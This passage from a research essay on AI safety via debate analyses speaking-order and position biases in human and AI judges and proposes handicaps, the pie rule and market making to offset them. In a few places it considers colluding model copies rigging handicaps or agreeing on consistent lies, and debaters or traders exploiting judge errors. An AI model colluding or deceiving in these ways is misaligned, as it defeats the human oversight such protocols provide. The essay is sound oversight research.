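This second test used debates from debate.org, chosen so that the side with the last word had won half the audience votes. GPT-3.5 still picked that side 64% of the time. Human audiences seem to have had a similar leaning, since the last speaker won the audience's verdict in 67.5% of about 6,000 debates on the site. But the side arguing against the motion usually spoke last, so some of this advantage may come from opposing the motion.

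GPT-3.5 and the GPT-4 of that time are far weaker than current models, so these percentages are not a reliable guide to today's judges. Distinguishing the order of the speeches from the order of the names is still useful for measuring an order effect.

Speaking last may help a debater more than an extra rebuttal does. When Elasky and colleagues removed the rebuttal rounds from debates about code and logic problems, leaving a solution and a single independent critique, the judge's accuracy didn't measurably change. If rebuttals add so little, a judge who favours the last speaker is probably influenced more by the lack of a reply than by the content of the final speech. However, a judge can check the answers to code and logic problems, and rebuttals may help more with moral questions.

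The 2024 experiments by Kenton and colleagues seem at first to contradict this. The researchers expected Bob, the second speaker, to have an advantage in sequential debates, but switching between sequential and simultaneous turns had little effect on how often the judge was right. Running every debate again with the order reversed made no significant difference either.

But the judge's accuracy is a poor measure of an order effect. The correct answer came first in some debates and second in others, so a bias towards Bob helps the correct answer about as often as it hurts it. In the invented example from earlier, Alice had the better answer and won 78% of debates when speaking second and 61% when speaking first. The average is 69%, against 70% if order had made no difference. An order effect of 17 percentage points would lower the judge's accuracy by only about one point, which an experiment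 could easily miss, but it would still distort the rewards of debaters trained on those verdicts.

### Human judges and detective stories

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, found an advantage for the first speaker. They had AI models debate who was guilty in four short detective stories. One debater accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. Each gave three speeches, which described the case, argued for the accusation and rebutted the opponent. The study mainly tested whether rhetorical tricks such as jargon or extra length would sway people, so in most of the debates one debater used a trick. Each of 369 people read one debate, without seeing the story, and picked the suspect they thought was guilty.

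Readers were right 63% of the time when the debater accusing the culprit spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second. Among the 72 people who read a debate without any tricks, the figures were 75% and 32%.

Anchoring is a plausible explanation, because the first speech was the first thing these people learned about the case, and the debater giving it could choose which facts to describe. The last word was also weaker than in most debates, because the rebuttals could not introduce new evidence. The format therefore favored the first speaker more than usual.

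The trouble is that the researchers never ran a story in both orders. In two of the stories the culprit's accuser always spoke first, and in the other two it always spoke second. The stories also differed greatly in how often people solved them:

| Story | Who spoke first | People who were right | AI judges who were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Our Quarterback Is Missing* | Accuser of the culprit | 72% | 3 of 6 |
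| *The Diamond Necklace* | Accuser of the culprit | 66% | 2 of 6 |
| *The Mystery of the Leprechaun's Trophy* | Accuser of the innocent suspect | 51% | 5 of 6 |
| *The Missing Briefcase* | Accuser of the innocent suspect | 29% | 3 of 6 |

The human figures come from the 242 people whose explanations the researchers analysed, and the AI figures from the four debates without tricks.

Comparing the two orders means comparing the top two stories with the bottom two. People may have done better on the top two because the culprit's accuser spoke first or because those stories were easier, and the data fit both explanations equally well. Liu and colleagues report a p-value below 0.001, but that calculation treats the 369 people as if each had received an order at random, when the order varied across only four stories. There are six ways to choose the two stories in which the culprit's accuser speaks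 first, so if order had no effect, the two easiest stories would both be in that group one time in six.

The paper also reports that people chose the debater using a trick 67% of the time when it spoke first and 50% when it spoke second. This difference reflects the same preference for the first speaker in the same four stories, so it isn't separate evidence.

Six AI models, from Claude Haiku 4.5 to GPT-5.4, judged the four debates without tricks. They sided with the first speaker in 9 of 24 verdicts, while people did so 71% of the time. People may well have given extra weight to the first account they read, because if the first speaker had simply had the better case in each story, the models should have leaned the same way. Twenty-four verdicts on four debates can't settle the question, but running each story in both orders would.

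Together with the votes on debate.org, this leaves the direction of the effect in people uncertain. Audiences there appeared to favour the last speaker, in debates where the sides could introduce new arguments and evidence as they went.

### Debates in which the speakers can change their minds

Some researchers use "debate" to mean a discussion in which several models work together on a problem. *When Order Matters* (Xu, Hooi and Qiao, 2026) studied this kind and found a large advantage for the first speaker. Each team had one strong model and two copies of a weaker one. The three spoke in a fixed order for four rounds and could change their answers at any time. There was no judge, and the majority answer in the last round became the team's answer.

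The researchers tested ten combinations of models on about 800 multiple-choice questions, once with the strong model speaking first and once with it speaking last. They measured influence on the questions where the strong and weak models had given different answers when working alone and the team's final answer was one of those two. The team chose the strong model's answer in 79.84% of these cases when that model spoke first and in 58.83% when it spoke last. The team's accuracy was 68.78% when the strong model spoke first and 66.43% when it spoke last.

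The second gap is much smaller for two reasons. The measure of influence excludes more than half of the questions, and the strong model is sometimes wrong when the weak ones are right. Both speaking orders did better than the strong models working alone, which got 62.32% of the questions right.

The first speaker seems to have an advantage because later speakers defer to earlier ones. Only the first speaker in the first round answers without having read anyone else. When Xu and colleagues instructed the strong model to be less agreeable, it regained 9.55 of the 21 percentage points of influence it had lost, even though it still spoke last. Alice and Bob can't defer to each other, because each has to defend one answer to the end. This source of first-speaker advantage should therefore be absent from a debate before a judge, so the 21-point loss is little help in estimating how much compensation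 such a debate needs.

Even in cooperative debates, the advantage doesn't always go to the same speaking position. Xu and colleagues describe an experiment by Zhang and colleagues (2026) in which the models wrote their answers independently and only the placement of the answers in the text varied. Answers placed later had more influence.

An early advantage can also fade. In *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (Bandaru, Bindley and colleagues, 2025), a Republican, a Democrat and a neutral agent discussed four political topics in all six speaking orders. Each debate had opening statements, ten rounds of discussion and closing statements. After every speech, another model scored how strongly each agent agreed with a given position. Order significantly affected the scores on abortion, climate change and gun violence. All three agents started further to the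 right when the Republican opened and further to the left when the Democrat did. By the closing statements, whether a partisan or the neutral agent had opened made little difference.

These agents weren't competing for a verdict, so the experiment can't show who would have won. It does suggest that the length of a debate matters, because the opening speaker influenced the transcript of the first two rounds, but a judge who waited until the end might not have noticed that influence.

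### Judges that favour a place on the page

AI judges have position preferences even without rebuttals. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) gave AI judges 15 appeal cases on which human judges had disagreed. AI advocates wrote an argument for each party without seeing the other side's, so neither side could rebut the other. The judges saw the two arguments in random order. Suttle and Lillis point out that a judge who chose by position could then seem hard to persuade, because good and bad advocates would each get the favored position, and so win, about half the time.

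Showing a judge each pair of texts in both orders reveals any bias toward the first or second text. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four models each compared 1,200 pairs of summaries in both orders. The winner changed in 24% of pairs for GPT-OSS-120b and in 53% for DeepSeek-V3.1.

An organiser can't set a compensation directly from how often swapping the order of two texts changes the winner. A judge that always picked the first text would change the winner every time, while one that tossed a coin would do so half the time without favouring either position. No handicap would fix the coin-tossing judge. To set a compensation, the organiser needs to know how often the judge picks the first text when every pair appears in both orders.

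*Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports how far 21 judges were from choosing each of the two positions equally often. Gemini 2.5 Pro was 0.2 percentage points from an even split. Qwen 3 8B, a small model, was 19.2 points from one, so it chose one position about 69% of the time. Large models and those that reason before answering were usually less biased, though not reliably. The researchers had predicted that GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 would all be within 5 points of an even split, but only Gemini 3.1 Pro was.

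Even closely related models can differ in how much order biases them. Gemini 2.5 Flash was 12.5 points away from an even split, about seventy times as far as Gemini 2.5 Pro. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini preferred the first response on 21 of 29 questions, and GPT-4.1-mini did so on 17, which could be chance. An organiser who replaced the judge with a newer version would have to measure the new judge's bias.

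According to *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), human judges had a position bias similar to GPT-4-Turbo's, while the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo had a much larger one. Those debates were simultaneous, so neither side had the last word.

*Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) gives some reason to think that position mainly decides the cases a judge can't work out. When a verdict stayed the same after the order changed, it matched the reference answer 60–69% of the time, depending on the judge. When the verdict changed, the judge's original choice was right only 47–51% of the time, which is no better than guessing. We would expect this pattern if position shifted the log-odds by a similar amount in every case, since a small shift changes the winner only when the two sides are close.

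In *Tampered ML* (2026), judges had to choose between a plan for machine-learning research and a copy in which researchers had planted a flaw. Claude Opus 4.6 had one of the clearest position biases in the study and often chose the sound plan in one order but not the other. When it did so, it identified the planted flaw in 92% of its explanations for the correct choice. It could evidently find the flaw, but whether it did depended on which plan it read first. Speaking order in a debate can therefore determine whether the judge notices a good point at all, and a handicap on the final score would be a crude remedy.

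### Why a fixed compensation won't work

The results are easier to compare after converting them into the handicap that would cancel the effect for two equally good debaters. This handicap is half the difference in log-odds between speaking first and speaking second. The table takes each result at face value, as if speaking order or position explained all of it:

| Setting | Who decides | Who gains | Handicap for the other side |
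|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel game, 4 pixels, uncommitted liar | Image classifier | Second player | 0.37 |
| Pixel game, 4 pixels, committed liar | Image classifier | Second player | 0.12 |
| Moral questions, five of six pairings | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Second speaker | At least 0.25 |
| Debates from debate.org | GPT-3.5 | Last speaker | 0.56 |
| Detective stories | People | First speaker | 0.45 |
| Separate texts, no debate | Qwen 3 8B | One position on the page | 0.81 |
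| Separate texts, no debate | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Almost neither | 0.01 |

The figures for moral questions and detective stories are doubtful because they may partly reflect weak stances and easy stories, respectively. Most of the figures are probably also a little low, because pooling easy and hard cases hides part of the shift in log-odds. But no plausible correction would make them all equal. The two rows for the pixel game differ by a factor of three with the same judge, and the last two rows differ by much more with the same kind of task.

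The direction of the advantage is uncertain too. An organiser who relied on the pixel game might give every first speaker a handicap of 0.4. But if the detective-story result is right, the first speaker in an evenly matched debate of that kind already wins 61% of the time, and the handicap would raise this to 70%.

Going second is likely to help when debaters can answer each other freely and the judge weighs each speech on its merits. A judge who tends to stick with the first account could give the first speaker the advantage instead, especially if the rules bar new evidence from the final speeches. Compensation for speaking order would therefore have to be able to go to either debater, unlike komi, the points that White always receives in Go for moving second. Its size would depend on the protocol and the judge.

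## Using the pie rule to settle who speaks first

Since no fixed handicap will suit every debate, the debaters could use the pie rule to set a new one each time. In the vacation debate, Alice still argues for Alaska and Bob for Bali. Alice names how many points the first speaker gets. Bob then decides whether to speak first and take the points or speak second without them. If Alice thinks the first speaker already has the advantage, she can name a negative number, so that the first speaker loses points.

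Points are only useful if the judge gives a score. When Irving and colleagues proposed komi for debate in 2018, they wrote that judges would have to produce smooth scores instead of plain wins and losses, and that it was unclear how to ask for them. They added that noisy verdicts could also work if the noise was large enough compared with the first player's advantage.

Noise in the judge's verdicts helps because it shows when a debate is close. If Bob's case is slightly better, a perfectly consistent judge picks Bob every time, just as it would if Alice had lost badly. A less consistent judge might pick Bob in five readings out of eight. Moving two votes to Alice would then change the result, but it wouldn't if she had lost 8–0.

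### Getting a score from the judge

Kenton and colleagues averaged eight verdicts per debate to get a smoother reward, but eight verdicts still give a coarse scale. Going from four verdicts in a debater's favor to five raises the debater's log-odds from 0 to 0.51, more than the 0.37 needed to even out the four-pixel game with an uncommitted liar. More verdicts would make the steps smaller, but they wouldn't help with a judge that gives the same verdict every time.

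Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, got a finer-grained score from a single reading. Their debaters argued over questions about a short story, and the judge, a version of GPT-4-Turbo, saw only the passages they quoted. When the researchers asked the judge how confident it was, its answers were too extreme. They then trained it on human verdicts from earlier experiments and used the probability it assigned to each debater's name when stating the winner. These probabilities were much better calibrated, meaning that answers given a 70% chance came closer to being right 70% of the time.

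A score like this makes it simple to add a handicap to the first speaker's log-odds. If the judge gives the first speaker a 45% chance of winning, the log-odds are −0.2. A handicap of 0.4 raises them to 0.2, or 55%, and the first speaker wins. If the judge gives the first speaker a 30% chance, the same handicap raises it only to 39%, and the second speaker still wins.

A handicap of 0.4 therefore changes the winner only when the judge gives the first speaker a probability between 40% and 50%. An overconfident judge rarely gives probabilities in that range, so offsetting the same advantage would take a larger handicap. Debaters who know the judge can allow for this when they bargain, but an organiser who knows only how often first speakers win can't.

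Calibration alone doesn't remove the order effect. A judge can overrate last speakers and underrate first speakers by the same amount, and its probabilities may still look calibrated across all debates.

The score may also serve as a training reward, and log-odds are not necessarily the best scale for that. Arnesen and colleagues compared debaters rewarded with the judge's confidence, its logarithm or its log-odds. Debaters trained on the plain confidence did best, though narrowly, as the other two versions won 41% and 42% of debates against them. An organiser could add the handicap in log-odds and convert the result back into a percentage before using it as a reward.

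Human judges can give percentages too. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), the judges stated probabilities, so the researchers could compare a judge's confidence before and after a debate.

### Why either debater would name the same handicap

A simple model illustrates how the bargaining could work. One debater is honest and the other is a liar, and both keep their answers throughout. Let t be the truth advantage, b the advantage of speaking second and k the handicap for the first speaker, all in log-odds. The honest debater's log-odds of winning are

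speaking first: t − b + k

speaking second: t + b − k.

Suppose the honest debater names k. The liar picks whichever order is worse for the honest debater, whose log-odds are then t − |k − b|. The honest debater maximizes this by naming k = b. Now suppose the liar names k. The honest debater picks the better order and gets t + |k − b|. The liar minimizes this by also naming k = b.

Either way, the honest debater's log-odds equal the full truth advantage, t, in both speaking orders, so the debaters can't remove that advantage by bargaining.

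The best handicap doesn't depend on t. A debater who is very overconfident about Alaska should name the same number as one who secretly thinks Bali is better, so the judge can't use the handicap to work out who is lying.

The six-pixel game with an uncommitted liar can supply some numbers. The honest player won 67.4% of games when going first and 81.5% when going second. The log-odds are 0.73 and 1.48. Half their sum gives t ≈ 1.10, and half their difference gives b ≈ 0.38. These are the model's predictions for four handicaps:

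| Handicap for the first player | Honest player first | Honest player second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.4% | 81.5% | 74.4% |
| 0.18 | 71% | 79% | 75% |
| 0.38 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 0.58 | 79% | 71% | 75% |

With the right handicap, the honest player wins about 75% of games in either order. Without one, the average across the two orders was already 74.4%, so an organiser who tossed a coin for the order would get almost the same accuracy. The pie rule mainly makes the game more even, because each player's result no longer depends on a 14-point difference unrelated to how well it played.

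The gain in accuracy would be larger if order mattered more. With the same truth advantage and b = 1, the honest player would win about 52% of games going first and 89% going second, or 71% on average. The right handicap would raise that to 75%.

### What the win rates leave out

The model uses 67.4% and 81.5% as the chances of winning a single game, but they are averages over a large set of pictures. Chance probably played a small part in any one game, because the players searched so thoroughly for good pixels.

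If both players were perfect, a player who could win going first could also win going second, by the strategy-stealing argument. Whoever went first, the honest player would win on 67.4% of the pictures and the liar on 18.5%. Order would decide the result only on the remaining 14.1%.

The judge in this game gives every digit a numerical score, so the players could bargain over points. On one picture, the honest player might finish 3 points ahead when going second and 1 point behind when going first. Giving the first player a handicap of 2 extra points puts the honest player 1 point ahead in either order. On another picture, the honest player might finish 1 point ahead when going second and 3 points behind when going first. The right handicap is again 2, but now the liar wins by 1 point in either order.

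Under the pie rule, the honest player's win rate could therefore be from 67.4% to 81.5%, depending on how many of the disputed pictures resemble the first one. The model's 75% is a reasonable guess near the middle. A better estimate would require looking at the judge's scores as well as who won.

The same problem arises in debates with words. Speaking second may not help on most questions but help a lot on a few where a misleading last speech works especially well. A fixed handicap based on the average advantage would then be wrong for nearly every debate. The pie rule has an advantage here because the debaters can read the question before they name a number.

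### Who should choose

The debaters may not know b exactly. Suppose the proposer misjudges it by 0.2 in the six-pixel example and names a handicap of 0.18 or 0.58. A chooser who knows the correct value takes the better position, so the honest debater wins about 71% of the time if the liar chooses and 79% if the honest debater chooses.

Letting the honest debater choose would be best, but the organiser doesn't know which debater is honest. Tossing a coin to decide who proposes barely reduces accuracy, since the honest debater's win rates as proposer and as chooser average 74.9%. The toss does matter to the debaters, because it shifts their chances of winning by 7 to 8 percentage points. This is about half the effect of tossing for speaking order with no handicap when order is worth 14 points.

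Using no handicap is the same as naming a handicap of 0, which in this example is off by 0.38. The pie rule therefore makes the result less dependent on luck only if the proposer's error is smaller than the order effect. If position hardly affects the judge, as seemed true of Gemini 2.5 Pro when it compared separate texts, the proposer might easily name a handicap further from the correct one than 0 is, and tossing a coin for order would then be fairer than using the pie rule.

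A debater could learn the right handicap from experience, but slowly. It would need about 270 debates in each order, with the same judge and handicap, to tell 71% from 79%. A training run can easily provide that many, but an experiment with paid human judges usually can't. People may also change how they judge as they see more debates.

In many experiments, the two debaters are copies of one model. If the proposer mistakenly thinks a handicap of 0.18 is fair, the chooser probably does too, so it has no reason to prefer either position and can't exploit the mistake. One of the copies still benefits by luck. If training rewards each copy for winning, choosers should gradually learn which position is better at the usual handicap, and proposers should learn to adjust the handicap.

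The pie rule requires the copies to compete over the handicap as hard as they compete over the answer. A model that has decided beforehand which answer should win could name an absurd handicap as proposer and accept the worse position as chooser. An organiser could cap the handicap to limit the damage, or watch for handicaps far from the usual range.

### Points, words and turns

The judge reads the same speeches whatever the points handicap is, and the organiser adds the points afterwards. It is probably best not to tell the judge about the handicap, because a judge who knew Alice had a head start might try to correct for it.

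The debaters do know about the handicap, though, and this can affect how they argue. Irving and colleagues note that a Go player who is behind will start a risky fight, since losing by more is no worse than losing by a little. A debater who expects to lose may likewise search for an unusual argument that might prove important, or try a misleading one. The first speaker's handicap could put the second speaker in that position late in a close debate. Irving and colleagues suggest rewarding debaters according to the judge's score instead of a simple win or loss, so that a gamble that usually makes things worse lowers their average reward.

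If the judge gives only a win-or-lose verdict, the debaters could bargain over a lottery in which the organiser turns some fraction of the first speaker's losses into wins, much as a weighted lottery can settle ties in Go. In the six-pixel game, neither order has an advantage when that fraction is about 12%. But the honest player then wins only 71% of games, compared with 74.4% when a coin toss decides the order. The lottery lowers the win rate because it is as likely to overturn a clear verdict as a close one, whereas points on a graded score mostly affect close ones.

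Word limits could also offset the advantage of speaking order. Alice could propose 150 words per speech for the first speaker and 120 for the second, and Bob could then choose which speaker to be. Kenton and colleagues already use word limits to balance their debates, though the organisers set them without bargaining. They tried limits of 50, 100 and 150 words for the critic, which speaks second. A critic that ran over lost reward in proportion to the excess, so it could in effect trade reward for extra words.

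The limits also kept the critic from explaining its objections fully, even where a longer explanation might have helped the judge. Kenton and colleagues call for less restrictive ways to balance the game. A points handicap would be less restrictive, but it works best against an advantage of fixed size. If the critic can gain more by writing more, a handicap that was fair for a 150-word critique will be too small for a 500-word one, so the debaters would probably need a word limit as well.

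Word limits can also change the truth advantage, because refuting a false claim often takes more words than making it. Suppose that cutting the second speaker's limit makes the two orders equal, but also makes lies harder to refute, so that t falls from 1.10 to 0.80. The honest debater then wins 69% of debates in either order. Either debater would still want to name this limit, because the one who names it only tries to leave the other with no better position to choose. The pie rule would then make the debate fair between first and second speakers but less useful to the judge.

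An extra turn has a similar effect but is harder to adjust. If Alice speaks first and receives a closing rebuttal, she can answer Bob's final speech, but she also has the last word, which may reverse the advantage instead of removing it. The debaters can't agree on a third of a turn, although they could make the extra speech very short.

The value of another turn also varies a lot. When Kenton and colleagues made their judge weaker, the debaters learned to exploit its mistakes sooner, but a rebuttal from the first speaker offset this. Rebuttals made no measurable difference in Elasky and colleagues' debates.

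*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* compares the judge's initial and final probabilities for the correct answer and expresses the gain in bits, which is one way to measure what the turns contribute. If the probability rises from 50% to 80% over two rounds, the gain is log₂(0.8/0.5) ≈ 0.68 bits, or 0.34 per round. An organiser who lets debaters trade turns could use this measure to check whether the judge learns less. If they trade points instead, there is much less to check, because the number and length of speeches stay the same.

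### A choice without a price

In Public Forum, a US school debate format for teams of two, the team that wins a coin toss chooses either its side or its speaking position, and the other team makes the remaining choice. The 2025–26 *High School Unified Manual* of the National Speech & Debate Association, the largest US organisation for school debating, requires a toss before every round.

Many teams want to speak second. In DebateUS's *More Thoughts From Bilal*, a debater reports that his or her team picks second "almost unconditionally", though a judge who strongly favoured one side might lead it to choose the side instead. Caspar Arbeeny, of Case Western Reserve University, gives several reasons for speaking second:

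- The second team can prepare its next speech while the first team is using its own preparation time.
- It hears what the first team has chosen to emphasise and can ignore everything else.
- It can slip a new argument into the final speech, which is against the rules but leaves the first team no chance to object.

The advantage in preparation time might not exist for AI debaters, since an organiser can let both think for as long as they need before each speech. The other two advantages would still apply.

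The loser of the toss can partly offset the disadvantage by taking the easier side. Suppose speaking second adds 0.38 to a team's log-odds and having the easier side adds 0.2. If the winner of the toss speaks second and the loser takes the easier side, the winner of the toss wins 54% of debates between equal teams. If the toss decided only the order and the sides were random, the winner of the toss would win 59%. The rule would be perfectly fair only if the choice of order and the choice of side were worth the same.

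Under the pie rule, one team would name a compensation, most obviously in speaking time, and the other would then choose whether to speak first or second. Arbeeny considers the second summary speech the greatest benefit of speaking second. The first team must condense 16 minutes of argument into its summary, while the second team can concentrate on whatever that summary kept. Each summary lasted two minutes at the time, and Arbeeny mentions that some people wanted to give a third minute to the first team only.

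NSDA's *Public Forum Pilot Rules 2019-2020* (2019) added a minute to each summary and a minute to each team's preparation time so that debaters could respond in more depth. The 2025–26 manual still gives both teams three minutes for the summary. The change may have made the first summary easier to give, but because both teams got the extra time, it did not compensate the first team for its position.

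Some coaches think the first team also has an advantage. Aarron Schurevich, in Rostrum's *The Other Side of the Coin (Flip)* (2012), notes that the first team's rebuttal speaker has four minutes to answer a four-minute case. The second team's rebuttal speaker has the same four minutes but should have to answer both the first team's case and its rebuttal, which together last eight minutes. Schurevich argues that this offsets the second team's advantage of speaking last, provided judges treat any argument the second team leaves unanswered as conceded. Arbeeny disagrees and would choose to speak second even with judges who apply this rule.

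Neither of them gives win rates by speaking order, so their disagreement is hard to settle. Many teams choose to speak second, which is some evidence of an advantage but little evidence of its size, since a team would choose second for a gain of one percentage point in win rate as readily as for ten. If teams had to propose a compensation, their proposals would show how much they thought speaking second was worth.

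Other school formats set the compensation in advance. In Lincoln–Douglas debate, which has one student on each side, the affirmative speaks both first and last. It gives three speeches of six, four and three minutes, while the negative gives two of seven and six. Both speak for 13 minutes, but the negative can answer for longer without a break. Schurevich presents the longer rebuttal as compensation for the affirmative's place in the speaking order and leaves open whether it is enough. The NSDA could find out by recording how often each side wins and adjusting the minutes, as Go organisations did with komi. It would still have to separate the effect of the order from the effect of the side, because the affirmative always goes first.

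## Using the pie rule to settle who argues which answer

The organiser could instead fix the speaking order and let the debaters bargain over the answers. Alice names a handicap for whoever argues for Alaska, and Bob then picks which destination to argue for. This is as fair to the debaters as bargaining over speaking order, but the verdict no longer helps anyone choose between the destinations.

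### What a fair price does to the verdict

Call the answers A and B. Let t be the log-odds that A wins a debate without a handicap, and let k be the handicap added to A's score. A then wins with log-odds t + k. The chooser takes A if this is positive and B if it is negative, so the proposer's log-odds of winning are

−|t + k|.

The proposer does best by naming k = −t, which gives each answer an even chance.

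Now suppose A is correct and t is 1.10, the truth advantage estimated earlier from the six-pixel game:

| Handicap for the correct answer | Correct answer wins | Chooser takes | Proposer wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | Correct answer | 25% |
| −0.50 | 65% | Correct answer | 35% |
| −1.10 | 50% | Either | 50% |
| −1.50 | 40% | Wrong answer | 40% |

Someone who knew nothing about the question could follow the verdict and be right 75% of the time if there were no handicap. The handicap that both debaters want would reduce this to 50%, which is no better than chance.

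Bookmakers do something similar with point spreads. When they expect a football team to win by seven points, a bet on that team pays only if it wins by more than seven. About half of these bets lose, and you could learn little about which teams were better from seeing which bets paid.

The verdict is still informative when the debaters predict the judge wrongly. If both think t is 0.50 when it is really 1.10, they settle on a handicap of −0.50 and the correct answer wins 65% of the time. As they get better at predicting the judge, that rate falls towards 50%.

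Fairness and oversight conflict when debaters use the pie rule to settle who argues which answer. A fair game gives each player an equal chance of winning, but oversight requires the correct answer to win more often than the wrong one. When the debaters bargain over answers, they cancel the advantage of arguing for the correct one, which is what the organiser is trying to measure. Bargaining over speaking order doesn't create this conflict, because speaking first has nothing to do with being right.

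A coin toss avoids the conflict. If it decides who argues for A, each debater's chance of winning is ½ × 75% + ½ × 25% = 50%, and the correct answer still wins 75% of debates. The debater assigned the wrong answer is at a disadvantage in that debate, but this evens out over many debates. The pie rule would make each debate fair as well, but would remove the whole truth advantage.

An organiser could also cancel the truth advantage by accident. Suppose the first speaker always argues for A, and speaking second adds 0.38 to a debater's log-odds. With a handicap of k, the first speaker's log-odds are 1.10 − 0.38 + k. A handicap of 0.38 would cancel only the order effect, but the debaters will settle on −0.72, which brings the log-odds to zero and cancels the truth advantage too. The organiser therefore has to assign the answers before the debaters bargain over who speaks first.

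### Reading the answer from the price

The best reply to these objections is that the handicap now contains the information. If the debaters settle on a handicap of −1.10 for A, they expect A to win 75% of the time without it. The organiser could ignore the verdict and accept whichever answer the debaters handicapped.

Following the prices can be more accurate than following the judge's verdict. Suppose the judge picks the correct answer 75% of the time on 90 questions out of 100, but only 25% of the time on the other ten, where a misleading argument works especially well. With one debate per question and no handicap, the judge is right on about 70% of the questions (0.9 × 75% + 0.1 × 25%). Prices don't depend on luck in a single debate, so if the debaters know the judge's habits, their prices point to the correct answer on all 90 of the easier questions and to the wrong answer on the other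 ten. An organiser who follows the prices is then right 90% of the time.

On the remaining ten questions, though, the price points to the wrong answer, with as much apparent confidence as on the other 90. This is because it predicts which answer will persuade the judge, and that may not be the true one. There could be far more than ten such questions with judges like the people in Carro and colleagues' experiment, who picked the correct statement 57.6% of the time after a debate.

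Some errors of this kind look predictable. Kenton and colleagues read 24 debates that their strongest judge got wrong. Twelve were about logic puzzles, and in 11 of those the judge made a logical error, often after the losing debater had correctly identified the flaw in the opponent's argument. In six of the other twelve, the question was ambiguous and the dishonest debater read it in a way that suited the wrong answer. Debaters who had learned to expect such errors would allow for them in the price, so more training would make the price a better forecast of the judge's mistakes as well as of its correct verdicts.

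The organiser also has to hold some debates to give the proposer a reason to name an accurate price. A proposer who is off by 0.2 wins 45% of the time, and one who is off by 0.5 wins 38%, but neither loses anything if the organiser reads the price and never holds the debate. Holding a random tenth of the debates might be enough if the debaters can't tell in advance which ones, although the average penalty would then be a tenth as large.

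The penalty for proposing unfair terms works only if the chooser takes the better side. Two colluding copies of a model could already make a debate lopsided when they bargained over speaking order. When they bargain over who argues which answer, they could handicap B and so decide which answer the organiser accepts. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters when both seem honest, but warned that the two could then agree on a consistent set of lies.

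A simpler way to get a forecast is to ask a separate model, before an ordinary debate, for the probability p that A will win. The model scores ln p if A wins and ln(1 − p) if B wins, so it does best on average by stating the probability it believes. If A's true chance is 75%, for example, stating 75% scores −0.56 on average, while stating 50% scores −0.69 and stating 90% scores −0.65. The organiser doesn't have to handicap the debate, so the verdict still favours the correct answer.

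In *Open consultancy*, Roger (2024) suggests a related method called distilled debate. An expert model predicts how a debate would end, and the organiser uses the prediction as the final answer. This removes the noise in single verdicts, but people can no longer read the arguments behind the decision.

### Market making

Hubinger (2020), in *AI safety via market making*, built a whole oversight method around a forecast of human judgement. For a yes-or-no question, it works like this:

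1. A predictor model states the probability that a human will answer yes at the end of the procedure.
2. An adversary model writes an argument meant to move the human as far as possible from that prediction.
3. The predictor reads the argument and states a new probability.
4. The two models repeat this until the probability stops changing.

After training, the developers keep the predictor and discard the adversary.

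The predictor acts like a market maker, who quotes a price and trades with anyone at that price, and the adversary acts like a trader who can change what the shares are worth. Suppose the predictor gives "yes" a 60% chance. A share that pays a dollar if the answer is yes then costs 60 cents, and a share that pays a dollar if the answer is no costs 40 cents. If the adversary has an argument that will raise the chance to 80%, it can spend a dollar on "yes" shares that will soon be worth $1.33. If it has an argument that will lower the chance to 30%, it can spend the dollar on "no" shares that will soon be worth $1.75. Any argument that moves the price is profitable, so if the price is stable, the adversary has no arguments left that would move it.

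Under the pie rule, the chooser exploits unfair terms by taking the better side, whereas the adversary in market making exploits a bad prediction by finding an argument that the predictor failed to anticipate. The predictor therefore has to account for every argument that might sway the human, including those that neither side in a debate would have used. Nobody needs an even chance of winning, so the prediction can stay at 75% without a handicap to bring the result back to 50%.

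The pie rule has the same weakness as a price on answers. Hubinger acknowledges that the procedure can settle on a falsehood if people find false arguments more convincing than true ones. The proposed defence is cross-examination, in which the adversary can question a saved copy of itself from when it wrote an earlier argument, and can inspect that copy's internal workings. If the argument contained a lie, exposing it moves the price back and earns the adversary a reward. An adversary that expects this has little to gain from lying.

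The adversary must also care only about its next argument. Otherwise it could release its information in small pieces and collect a reward for each. Hubinger traces this problem to an older proposal by Katja Grace, who suggested paying a liar whenever the liar's information changes your mind. A proposer under the pie rule can't do this, because it names only one price.

In the comments on Hubinger's post, one reader objected that market making can settle fewer questions than debate. Suppose the models have to find the sum of 1,024 numbers, and each argument may add only two. A debate can keep halving the list, as in the prime-counting example, and reach a single number in about ten steps. In market making, the human has to reach the sum from the arguments alone, which takes about a thousand arguments. Hubinger later let the adversary query the predictor on other questions, so that an argument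 about the whole list can use the predictor's totals for its halves. A forecast of a debate doesn't need this change, because the debate it predicts can already settle the question in about ten steps.

Tests of market making are at an early stage. Holmes (2024), in *Demonstration of AI Safety via Market Making*, had language models play both parts but did not build the training steps. Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues (2025), in *From Competition to Coordination*, ran the procedure on five sets of questions about facts, common sense and ethics. They used the same model for both parts and compared its final judgement with its first.

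Qwen models gained 6 to 10 percentage points on average, depending on the set. GPT models gained at most 2.7 points on average and lost a point on one set. The largest open GPT model got worse on four of the five sets. Gho and colleagues suggest that large models have less room to improve because they start out more accurate.

These experiments show that a model can sometimes improve its answers by arguing with itself, but they differ considerably from what Hubinger proposed. The model revised its own opinion rather than predicting a human's. It was not trained for either role, so nothing taught the trader to exploit a bad price. The stopping rule was also loose, requiring only that the last three predictions be within 20 percentage points of one another. A model that went from 45% to 50% to 60% would count as settled, although it had just changed its answer. Gho and colleagues say they did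 not test the method with a deceptive trader.

### Letting the debaters choose freely

The debaters could also choose their answers without setting a handicap, as in the 2018 proposal by Irving and colleagues. They leave the choice to the debaters so that the organiser doesn't have to define what it means to fool the judge, and so that the training doesn't explicitly reward deception. A lawyer in court, by contrast, has to defend the client whether or not the client is guilty.

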